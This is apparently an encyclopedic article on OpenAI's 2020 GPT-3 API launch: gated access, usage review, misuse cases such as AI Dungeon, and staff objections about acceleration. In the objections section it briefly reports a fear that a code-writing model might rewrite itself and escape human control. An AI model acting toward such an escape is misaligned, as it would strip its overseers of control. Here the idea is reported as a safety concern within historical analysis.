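# OpenAI's 2020 launch of the GPT-3 API and the safety objections to it

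## GPT-3, OpenAI and the decision to sell access

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, launched its first commercial product, a service that let customers' programs send text to the language model GPT-3 and receive the model's continuation. OpenAI (2020) called it the OpenAI API (application programming interface) and opened it as a private beta, a trial for selected applicants. The company did not publish GPT-3's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run and alter it without its maker, but API customers could only use GPT-3 remotely, through the cloud.

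Fifteen months before the launch, OpenAI had described itself as a company that did not make commercial products. Within a year of the launch, a group of its employees had left and founded a rival, Anthropic. Several of them had helped build GPT-3. Later accounts attribute the break partly to disagreements about how OpenAI released and sold its models, and usually cite the GPT-3 API as the example.

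### What GPT-3 could do

A language model predicts how a piece of text continues. GPT-3 does this one word or word fragment at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI trained it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its weights (also called parameters) to improve its predictions.

Earlier models worked in much the same way, but getting one to do a particular job usually meant collecting thousands of examples of that job and training the model further on them. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a large enough model could skip that step and infer the task from its prompt. In their translation example, the user types the instruction "Translate English to French", then "sea otter", an arrow and "loutre de mer", and finally "cheese" and another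 arrow. The natural continuation is "fromage", so a model that continues the text this way has translated the word. Toby Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, his Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI laboratories share their work, points out that the model must have learned some French in training (about 7 per cent of GPT-3's training text was not in English) and must also work out from the prompt what the user wants it to do.

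The weights do not change while this happens. Brown and colleagues typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048 fragments GPT-3 could take in at once. Someone with no training in machine learning could therefore set the model to a new task by typing. This made GPT-3 easy to sell, but also made it hard for OpenAI to list in advance what people would do with it.

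Most of the improvement over the previous model, GPT-2, came from size. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion, and according to Shevlane it took more than a hundred times as much computation to train. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2021) calls the two models "functionally similar" and gives 570 gigabytes of training text for GPT-3 against 40 for GPT-2. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions of GPT-3, which show the effect of size. Given examples, the full model got every two-digit addition right, about 80 per cent of three-digit ones and roughly one in ten with five digits. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit sums right. On analogy questions from the old SAT college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65 per cent, while applicants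 averaged 57 per cent. It was weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it could not spell a word backwards.

The experiment most directly relevant to misuse tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the headlines and subheadings of 25 articles from newser.com, along with three real articles as examples, and had it write about 200 words for each. Around 80 participants in the United States then saw each headline with either the real article or GPT-3's, and judged correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers ran the same test with a deliberately bad model, and participants were right 86 per cent of the time. Accuracy mostly fell as the models grew, from 76 per cent for the smallest GPT-3 to 55 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter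 version. A second test with articles of about 500 words again gave 52 per cent for the full model.

This is good evidence that GPT-3 could write short news copy that passes for a journalist's, but weaker evidence about harm. The participants were ordinary readers who judged the articles by the text alone. The model had no access to the facts behind the headlines, so a reader who checked the details could often have identified its articles. Brown and colleagues also thought that detection software might do better than people. The quiz did not measure whether anyone believed the articles or changed their mind. Still, OpenAI had withheld a much weaker model the year before because it feared this kind of use.

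### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full model. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, faked social media posts and spam among the likely abuses. OpenAI published the weights of a version with 117 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full size. In May it released a version with 345 million and called the approach staged release, which meant publishing small versions first and allowing time to see how people used them before publishing larger ones. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

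Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, and his account of the decision relies largely on OpenAI staff, whom he gave pseudonyms. CAMERON, a senior employee, recalled that colleagues who tried the model during 2018 grew uneasy, and some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. He remembered generating fake stories about Brexit in an airport and being startled at how good they had become. But he also described the withholding as partly symbolic. OpenAI expected progress to speed up and wanted researchers to get used to holding models back before the models were dangerous enough to require it.

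The plan's weakness was that others could replicate the model, as OpenAI's researchers had conceded in the original announcement. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had donated, and stressed that the two students had no previous experience with language models. Salesforce, a software company, published a slightly larger model in September. Shevlane estimates that such releases overtook OpenAI's efforts within four to seven months.

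Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 model and intended to publish it, though his version later proved weaker than he had thought. Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, talked him through the ways propagandists might use it, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the control of far more capable AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would do little damage, but that a habit of caution among AI developers would matter a great deal once they were building dangerous systems. Leahy dropped his plan. The debate over GPT-3 again involved both what people might do with a model now and what its release might teach or push other developers to do next.

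When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and said it was completing its original plan so that others would have a full test case to learn from. CAMERON told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision. The two explanations are compatible, though the second reflects less well on staged release. The lack of evidence of misuse may mean that the fears were exaggerated, or that GPT-2 was still too unreliable to be worth a propagandist's time. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output of such models improved.

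The fairly plain lesson for GPT-3 was that published weights cannot be recalled, and that a schedule for publishing them holds only until someone else publishes first. ROBIN, another of Shevlane's interviewees at OpenAI, described putting models behind an API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". Others were also less likely to publish first this time, since a model on GPT-3's scale was well beyond the budget of two students with donated computing time.

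### The company and its people

That scale was also the reason OpenAI needed money. It had begun in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the aim of making sure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, mostly in computing and staff, and that it had set up a profit-making arm to raise them. It called this arm a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in; anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. (The cap was not permanent: in 2025, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), the company planned to turn the arm into a public benefit corporation, a form of company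 that may put other goals alongside profit.)

In the same announcement, OpenAI said its roughly 100 employees would for now work "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", which seems odd given the launch of June 2020. The company hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe artificial general intelligence. Four months after the announcement, Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. In return, among other things, Microsoft became what OpenAI (2019) called its exclusive cloud provider, meaning that OpenAI would train and run its models on Microsoft's machines.

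Sam Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, was its chairman and chief technology officer. Mira Murati ran its work on applied AI and partnerships. She, Brockman and their colleague Peter Welinder signed the API announcement. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who was vice president of safety and policy, and Clark were on the other side of the later split. All three had signed the GPT-2 announcement but did not sign the one for the API. This is weak evidence about their views on the API, since a company would ordinarily have its product staff announce a product.

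The employees who worried about what GPT-3 might lead to were largely the ones who had made it. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 to work on safety, but by 2020 he was vice president of research. Later accounts often call him the head of safety, which makes the dispute look like a quarrel between a safety department and the engineers. Big Technology (2025), in a profile based on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei, his friends, colleagues and competitors, reports that OpenAI put him in charge of the GPT-3 project and gave him 50 to 60 per cent of the company's computing power for it. The GPT-3 paper lists 31 authors, including Amodei, Clark, Tom Brown, who is listed first, and Jared Kaplan, all of whom became founders of Anthropic. Amodei was openly enthusiastic about the model, telling the New York Times that it had an "emergent quality".

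According to the same profile, Amodei did not control when OpenAI released its models or how it deployed them. Those, he said, "are not things that you control just by training the models". This is his own description, given five years later as the head of a competitor, but it fits Shevlane's finding that GPT-3 involved different parts of the organisation as a research project and as a product.

### From research tool to product

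The product seems to have started as a convenience for OpenAI's own researchers. CAMERON told Shevlane that some of them proposed building a proper API in about "early January 2020". Staff could already chat with GPT-2 through Slack, and had noticed that they learned more about a large model when more colleagues tried it. An internal service would let anyone at the company query GPT-3 without having to set up the model themselves. CAMERON recalled that the aim at this stage was to speed up OpenAI's own research, and he did not think anybody had yet planned to sell the service.

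People who used the tool soon began to think that it "might be good enough to be like a product". CAMERON connected this with the Microsoft agreement. He said that OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money" and that showing it could do so would help its relationship with Microsoft.

This account comes from one anonymous employee, who was unsure of the exact month and did not credit the idea of selling to anyone in particular. OpenAI's launch post supports part of it. The post said that many of the company's own teams were using the API so that they could focus on research and leave the engineering of large computer systems to others. CAMERON spoke of a slight financial incentive, whereas Brockman, Murati and Welinder openly presented commercial products as one of the ways to make sure OpenAI had enough funding to succeed. The API opened two weeks after the GPT-3 paper appeared.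 If CAMERON's date is roughly right, it had gone from an internal proposal to a service for outside customers in about five months.

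## Gated access: what OpenAI controlled and what it allowed

OpenAI gated access to GPT-3 when it opened the API in June 2020. Only approved users could reach the model, and they did so through a service that let OpenAI watch, limit or end their use. Gated access differs from other ways of releasing a model in who can use the model, who can see what they do with it, and whether the owner can withdraw it later.

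| Way of releasing | Who can use the model | Who can see the use | Can the owner withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone with the computers to run it | Only the user | No |
| Staged release | Anyone, but only the smaller versions at first | Only the user | Not for versions already out |
| Gated access | Users the owner has approved | The owner | Yes |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up | The owner | Yes |

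The staged release of GPT-2 was in effect an open release spread over nine months. The API became generally available in November 2021, when OpenAI stopped choosing users beforehand. This was still closer to gated access than the term "general availability" suggests, because the company could see what users did and cut them off.

### Why OpenAI chose an API

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that published weights would mostly have benefited big companies, whereas smaller ones could afford an API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* cited estimates that GPT-3 needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory and had cost over $12 million to train. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or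 ending the access of those responsible.

OpenAI listed misuse third among its reasons for offering an API, but it did not say the list was ranked, so the order proves little. The cost of running GPT-3 is a good argument for offering a hosted service, but not for withholding the weights, since a company can offer the service and release the weights too. Revenue and misuse are reasons to withhold them, because if anyone could have downloaded GPT-3, other cloud companies could have sold it, and a spammer whom OpenAI had cut off could have kept using it elsewhere. Because the same restriction served both sales and safety, OpenAI's choice of an API does not show which mattered more to it. The cases where a safety rule lost OpenAI business are better evidence.

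Altman was open about the commercial side. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) reported that he hoped Microsoft's large sales staff would eventually help sell the service.

### The rules

OpenAI revised its announcement on 18 September 2020, so the version now on its website is not a reliable guide to the rules at launch. VentureBeat's launch-day report quotes parts of the original. In June the API was a private beta for "qualified customers", free for the first two months. OpenAI promised to end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It had an academic access programme and was still "developing usage guidelines with users".

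By September the guidelines existed, and OpenAI's grounds for ending access also included intentional deception and applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their own users. Applications also had to pass a production review before going live. VentureBeat did not mention such a review in June. OpenAI may already have been reviewing applications by then, but the earliest firm evidence is from September.

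The reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported this kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. According to *Going live*, part of a Packt guide for developers, OpenAI counted an application as live once it served more than five people, including colleagues. A developer who went live without approval could lose access immediately.

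Suppose a small firm builds a tool to help hotel managers answer online reviews. A manager pastes in a guest's review, and GPT-3 drafts a reply of up to 100 words. The firm needs no approval while four of its own staff try out the tool, but it has to go through the five questions to sell it.

OpenAI probably supports this use, since it is ordinary business writing. How open-ended it is depends on the design. If whatever the manager types goes straight to GPT-3, the "review" could be an instruction to write anything. If the tool takes at most 1,000 characters, places them inside a fixed prompt and rejects anything that does not look like a review, it is fairly constrained. The risks are moderate. A draft might promise a refund the hotel never offered, or a dishonest manager might try to get the tool to praise his own hotel in a guest's voice. The firm could deal with misuse by making managers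 approve each reply before posting it, filtering the drafts and capping the number per day. Hotels whose identity the firm has checked are safer end users than anyone who signs up with an email address.

OpenAI did not publish a scoring rule, but it would probably have approved this version. It would almost certainly have refused the tool if the firm had added a button that wrote guest reviews in bulk from any description. The tool would then have mass-produced fake reviews, even with the same model and customers.

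OpenAI distinguished between open-ended and constrained applications. An open-ended application lets users generate large amounts of text from any prompt they choose, and OpenAI considered such applications especially easy to misuse. Its suggested constraints included human checks, limits on length or topic, content filters and active monitoring. It also prohibited some applications outright. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) records that in February 2021 the company clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. There was obvious demand for these tools, so OpenAI was turning away paying customers.

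On an undated and since retired application form for OpenAI's review, developers described their product in at most five lines, stated their limits on input and output, and listed their safeguards. They also recorded a short video of each feature handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI usually replied within two working days, which was long enough to spot a badly designed product but too short to learn how thousands of people would use a well-designed one.

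The form also covered quotas, which capped how much text an application could generate in a given period. OpenAI later said that rate limits, which it had introduced to curb spam and misleading content, also helped customers control their spending.

In September 2020 OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applicants for its separate academic programme but had admitted only "a very limited number", with early results from the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It was giving priority to research on fairness and representation. OpenAI decided which academics could study GPT-3, and those it admitted could examine the model's answers but not its weights.

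### Why nobody could read it all

OpenAI reported in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that, by March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3 and the API produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day. At 250 words a minute, reading one day's output would take 37,500 eight-hour shifts without a break. Reading a one per cent sample each day would keep 375 people busy full-time.

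OpenAI therefore had to rely on reviewing applications beforehand and on software afterwards. It said it reviewed every application and required safeguards such as rate limits, user verification or human checks. It also monitored for misuse and attacked some applications to find their weak points. Its content filter classed text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and OpenAI set it cautiously, accepting that it would flag more harmless text. The filter was separate from the model. OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy*, a later, undated document, reminds users that they are dealing with "the raw model" and refers them to the filter as something they can add.

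### Two tests of the gate

In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, ran a blog under the name Adolos that GPT-3 mostly wrote. OpenAI had not given Porr access, so he used the access of someone it had approved. In his own account, which REDEF reproduced, he wrote each title and introduction, added a photo and had GPT-3 write the rest. Over two weeks the blog had more than 26,000 visitors and gained about 60 subscribers, and Porr said that only one person had noticed GPT-3 was writing it. OpenAI did not stop him, and the public found out because he told them.

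TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) rightly doubted that the visitor numbers proved the blog had fooled its readers. A visitor might have left after two lines, or suspected a machine wrote it and not commented. Whatever the numbers show, the blog is still evidence about gated access, because OpenAI had approved one person and another was using the model. Production review could do little, because Porr had no app to submit for review. He published finished text on Substack, a newsletter site, where OpenAI had no control over it.

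It is less clear whether Porr broke a rule. The blog was fairly harmless, and none of the four abuses OpenAI named in June obviously covers it. The ban on intentional deception fits better, but the evidence for that wording dates from September. Porr would have broken the later sharing policy had it been in force, because it required anyone publishing text written with the API to disclose the AI's role so clearly that no reader could miss it.

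AI Dungeon was a harder case because OpenAI had given it access to the API. In this text adventure game, the player types any action and a language model writes what happens next, so it is about as open-ended as an application can be. Vanian lists its maker, Latitude, among the companies testing the API at launch, and OpenAI later used the game in its marketing.

According to OpenAI's account in a Wired article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. But Latitude writes in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it became aware of such stories in early 2021 and raised them with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy. If Latitude raised the problem first, the episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI's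 monitoring worked, though it still shows OpenAI's power over a customer.

Latitude says it could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games. It built its own, and did it badly. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. The system wrongly banned some people, and Latitude's moderators began reading private stories, which it says OpenAI required. Players later found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to train the game's version of the model, and Latitude then found some in OpenAI's base model as well. The game had therefore sometimes produced forbidden content itself, and players had lost their accounts over text they did not write. According to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*,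 the game's rating on Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6.

The monitoring also created a privacy risk, because a company can only watch for misuse by looking at what people write. In May 2021 someone posted about 100 extracts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a subcontractor's worker who was labelling text for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual content involving children. Neither the players nor Latitude had heard of this worker, and Latitude says that OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission.

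According to Techdirt, OpenAI and Latitude agreed in August that the game would stop blocking players whose input set off OpenAI's filter and would instead send that input to one of Latitude's own models. Latitude also stopped moderating stories by hand that month.

Gated access worked here in one important way, because ten months after launch OpenAI could still make Latitude change its product. That would have been impossible if Latitude had been running a downloaded copy of GPT-3. OpenAI did so even though this hurt a product it had been promoting. But it had admitted a game that allowed almost any input, and its new monitoring system came months later. Its control was also limited to its own model. Under the August arrangement, OpenAI could refuse to let GPT-3 answer a player, but another model could answer instead.

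### From private beta to open weights

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Other customers kept their access through the API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* describes the licence as exclusive. Microsoft later sold access through its own cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, it admitted only approved business customers and partners, who had to declare what they would use the models for.

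OpenAI ended the API's waitlist on 18 November 2021, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI attributed this to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more reliably, a free content filter and its ability to review and monitor applications. It also tightened the content rules. It began prohibiting adult material because its systems could not reliably tell harmful cases from acceptable ones, which was much the same problem Latitude had run into. The rules also prohibited political campaigning, malware and the promotion of self-harm. Developers still had to pass a review before launching a product.

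Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected or had not expected to be so common. Its rules and detection systems had focused on political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. In a pilot study, it found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and it came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

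This supports the third of OpenAI's original reasons. The company had guessed wrong about misuse and could correct its rules because it could see what people were doing. It also admitted it had been slow to act in some cases where it had no clear policy. The figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret, however, because OpenAI counted only the people it caught, did not say how many users it had checked, and was still considering whether to share statistics on safety incidents. Someone who, like Porr, published elsewhere under a false name might never have appeared in the count.

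OpenAI ended production review in stages. According to the changelog, developers no longer had to wait for approval from 25 October 2022, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. When reporters asked about the change the following March, OpenAI said that it had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. This could mean that the review had caught little, or equally that it had worked because developers read the rules and designed their products to pass. Brockman also gave a commercial reason, saying that OpenAI wanted to become "super friendly to developers".

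In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, the first it had released this way since GPT-2. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the larger model, with 117 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. The practical objection of 2020, that hardly anyone could run such a model, no longer applied. OpenAI wanted to reach governments and organisations that could not send their data to an outside service, and smaller organisations that could not afford its commercial models. *Open weights and AI for all* (OpenAI, 2025) adds a strategic argument, that countries would otherwise build on "autocratic AI". Competition also mattered. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) connects the release with Altman's remark, made after the success of the Chinese company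 DeepSeek's open models, that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history".

The misuse objection still applied, since OpenAI could not take these models back either, so it tested for the worst case before release. Its researchers retrained the larger model on specialised biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and made versions that would not refuse dangerous requests. Even these did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* adds that existing open models already came close to the retrained version on most of the biology tests, so the release would add little to what was already available. This gave OpenAI a stronger basis for its decision than it had for GPT-2, which it withheld and then released without any comparable test. The judgement covers only these two models, and OpenAI kept its most capable ones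 behind the API.

Some of the old controls have since returned. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations using its API. A consultant quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) compared the checks to the "know your customer" rules against money laundering. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI gave a model its highest rating for cybersecurity risk for the first time. The company said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that releasing it would require stronger safeguards.

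## The objections to launching and the case for it

The staff who objected to the launch did not publish their case at the time, so most of the evidence comes from people who spoke later. The fullest account is in the sixth chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), which covers the months around the launch and draws on interviews. Hao had interviewed Amodei in 2019, before the dispute, and she quotes one of the people who left with him. OpenAI and Altman did not cooperate with the book, so it lacks a defense from the people who decided to launch. An Anthropic employee has called Hao unreliable on Anthropic.

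Hao does not side with the objectors. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), the book's tenth chapter, she writes that those who fear AI will destroy humanity and those who want it as fast as possible are "preaching from the same bible". But her account still depends on the memories of people who had fallen out with each other.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, confirms part of Hao's account under his own name. He wrote that "plenty of safety-focused folk pushed back on various accelerating decisions" in a comment on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a 2022 post by Jacob Hilton, who worked at the company. He did not say that the API was one of those decisions. Keach Hagey's account of the feud for the Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished in March 2026, describes repeated fights among OpenAI's leaders in 2020 but does not mention the API. It is therefore fairly certain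 that safety-focused staff objected to some of OpenAI's decisions, but Hao is the main source for what they said about the API.

### Four objections

The broadest objection was that the launch would speed up AI development. In early 2020 few laboratories thought a bigger language model was worth millions of dollars. A public product that obviously worked would change their minds, and they would build stronger models sooner, leaving everyone less time to learn how to control them. On this argument, OpenAI should have drawn as little attention to GPT-3 as possible. Leahy, the student who had dropped his plan to publish GPT-2, told Shevlane that researchers used to regard scaling as "a very silly thing to do" and that OpenAI "just torched all of that". He called it potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done.

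Gated access let OpenAI cut off spammers, but it did not answer this objection, because Google could still learn from seeing the model demonstrated. Christiano remembered hearing different replies at OpenAI. Many colleagues thought that better hardware and other people's research set the pace of AI progress, so OpenAI had little effect on it. They also thought that who built advanced AI mattered more than when, and that little useful safety research was possible so far in advance.

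Some also argued that holding back would create a "hardware overhang", in which computers kept improving and someone could later scale up very suddenly, with more disruptive results. Christiano thought this effect was real and outweighed the loss of a few years' work by the safety researchers of the time. But he thought other harms from acceleration were bigger still, including the loss of time for the field of safety research to grow, and he concluded that OpenAI had not adequately considered the downsides of acceleration.

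Hilton pointed out that OpenAI's charter does address racing. In it, the company promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise covers only the end of a race, so it gave no guidance on whether to start selling GPT-3.

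Another objection was that OpenAI did not understand what it was selling. It had trained GPT-3 to predict text and had to find out afterwards what else the model could do. Hao reports that safety-focused staff worried most about GPT-3's ability to write code, because a system that wrote code well enough might eventually rewrite itself and escape human control. On this view, OpenAI should have delayed the launch if it could not say how far this ability went.

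For the GPT-3 of 2020 this fear was remote. The model returned text to a customer, and writing a program did not change its own weights. OpenAI's limited knowledge of the model was also a reason to open the API, because CAMERON had noticed that the company learned more about its models when more people tried them. But making this argument also means accepting the objectors' premise, since it implies that customers would find abilities OpenAI had missed. The safety-focused staff had also played a part here. *Gods and Demons* lists code generation among several commercially important lines of work that had begun at OpenAI as safety projects.

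The financial objection was that OpenAI would find it expensive to withdraw a model once customers had built products on it and OpenAI relied on their payments. The company also had obligations to Microsoft. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, it said that building a product was the obvious way to cover its computing costs but "would mean changing our focus". It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. If one of those technologies turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI might have to disappoint its main funder to keep it off the market. According to *Gods and Demons*, Amodei also considered Altman's lack of transparency about the deal alarming and immoral, and thought it could endanger humanity.

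Hilton quotes paperwork that every investor signed, under which OpenAI's mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. That gave OpenAI a legal right to refuse, but it would still have needed computers afterwards. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had worked with OpenAI to build one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers for OpenAI's exclusive use. The AI Dungeon episode shows that OpenAI would act against a small customer, but it is poor evidence of how OpenAI would have treated Microsoft.

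Finally, Hao reports that safety-focused staff kept pushing for tighter controls once the API was open, and that their colleagues mostly overruled them. The staff presumably reasoned that a company should start with strict limits and relax them as its monitoring improves, because reviewers cannot foresee everything users will do and monitoring catches misuse only after it has happened. OpenAI answered that it could tighten the rules whenever it saw a problem. It did so with AI Dungeon, but only after players had been producing the material for some time, which is roughly what one would expect from the objectors' argument.

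### The case for launching

OpenAI's funding argument was that its mission required revenue. The company thought it had to build the most advanced systems itself to influence how advanced AI turned out, and it needed money to pay for them. This is a reasonable argument for having a product eventually, but a weaker one for launching in June 2020. Microsoft had committed $1 billion less than a year earlier, and CAMERON described the incentive to earn money as slight.

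What the money paid for also matters. Hilton estimated that in August 2022 OpenAI had about 100 researchers making models more capable, 30 working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and 15 on policy. The alignment work was a serious effort and might have been smaller without revenue. But most of the researchers were doing the work that worried the objectors, and Hilton thought OpenAI should put more into alignment.

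OpenAI's second argument was that it could learn things from real use that it could not learn from research. In 2022, it wrote that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. For example, it found gaps in existing tests of language models and began building new tests. It also found that basic safety research made its models more useful to customers. If that holds generally, a company that sells its models has a commercial reason to make them safer, at least in the ways customers notice.

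The API also let OpenAI use its lead while it lasted. Shevlane interprets the strategy as building models that few others could afford, then steering how people used them before similar models became widely available. ROBIN told him that OpenAI published its documentation partly "to shape how people think about the governance of language models". Some evidence suggests this worked. Cohere, in Canada, and AI21 Labs, in Israel, trained models like GPT-3 and sold access through APIs with very similar usage guidelines. AI21 followed OpenAI's guidelines so closely that, in its own version, the name "AI21" often linked to OpenAI's charter.

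The same two companies are also evidence for the objectors' case, since OpenAI had shown them that there was a business in training such models. The launch may have made rivals more eager to build models as well as more careful about releasing them.

### Did the launch speed up OpenAI's rivals?

CAMERON told Shevlane that GPT-3 existed "for a long time before the paper came out" and that OpenAI's researchers delayed the paper, partly out of concern about how it might affect the development of artificial general intelligence. He thought the delay was too short to matter: "it's months, it doesn't really count". The team was also under pressure to publish because another laboratory might do so first.

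The researchers deliberately made the GPT-3 paper "really big, dull", filling it with graphs and analysis and giving little prominence to the model's writing. They announced it on Twitter, whereas OpenAI had introduced GPT-2 with a blog post.

The API undid much of this. Worldwide Google searches for "GPT-3" in 2020 peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July, nearly two months after the paper and more than five weeks after the API opened. Shevlane also collected about 63,000 tweets mentioning GPT-3 that were posted between 12 and 22 July. The number of tweets rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most popular ones showed early users getting GPT-3 to write working software, and this ability, which had worried safety-focused staff most, made the model famous.

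GPT-3's fame does not by itself show that the API accelerated rivals' work, though. Rival researchers could already read the January 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues, which described how language models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. Holding the API responsible would require evidence that rivals acted because of the product. Hao's account of what they did separates the period after GPT-3 from the period after ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022.

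| Developer | After GPT-3 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Jeff Dean, head of research, urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model; the company's leaders did not adopt the idea | Leaders declared a "code red" |
| DeepMind | The laboratory gave large language models more resources | Google merged it with Google Brain to build Gemini |
| Meta | Researchers asked for resources, were turned down and scraped together their own | Mark Zuckerberg put the company's full weight behind the technology |
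| Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu | They added large models to their existing research | Companies and investors began funding very large models |

Researchers mostly acted after GPT-3, and the people who controlled the budgets acted after ChatGPT. Hao writes that GPT-3 was "massively accelerating a trend toward ever-larger models", but that the interest it aroused looks lacklustre beside the response to ChatGPT. GPT-3's effect was still considerable. Shevlane writes that by February 2022, DeepMind, Huawei, a South Korean company, and Microsoft together with the chipmaker Nvidia had all built similar models for research and kept them private.

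DeepMind's case shows how hard it is to isolate the launch's effect. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019, eight months before the API opened, and soon circulated a memo arguing for larger language models. DeepMind therefore already had an advocate for the idea when GPT-3 provided evidence for it.

Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, thought GPT-3 and the API had increased the focus on large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit". He saw advantages and disadvantages in this, and did not think OpenAI had predicted it. His last point is hard to reconcile with CAMERON's story, since the team delayed its paper out of fear of something like this. Perhaps the researchers foresaw the danger and the people planning the product gave it less weight.

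Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft of Hilton's post. In March 2026 Hilton added a note saying that he no longer held many of the opinions in it, without specifying which, and that OpenAI's leaders tended to make misleading statements. His remark about competition is probably among the more reliable parts of the post, because he was admitting a downside of his employer's decision while he still worked there.

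On this evidence, the launch probably brought some rival research forward but did not by itself start the spending race. The objectors could fairly add that ChatGPT ran on a successor to GPT-3 and came from the same business. If the API helped OpenAI release ChatGPT sooner, the launch had a larger indirect effect than the reaction in 2020 suggests.

### Scaling without releasing

Amodei is open to the obvious charge that he had done as much as anyone to cause the acceleration. Hao reports that after GPT-2, Amodei argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible but not immediately releasing them. Microsoft was about to deliver a machine with ten thousand of Nvidia's most powerful processors, and he wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. *Gods and Demons* describes his view as "accelerating AI development while throttling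 AI adoption".

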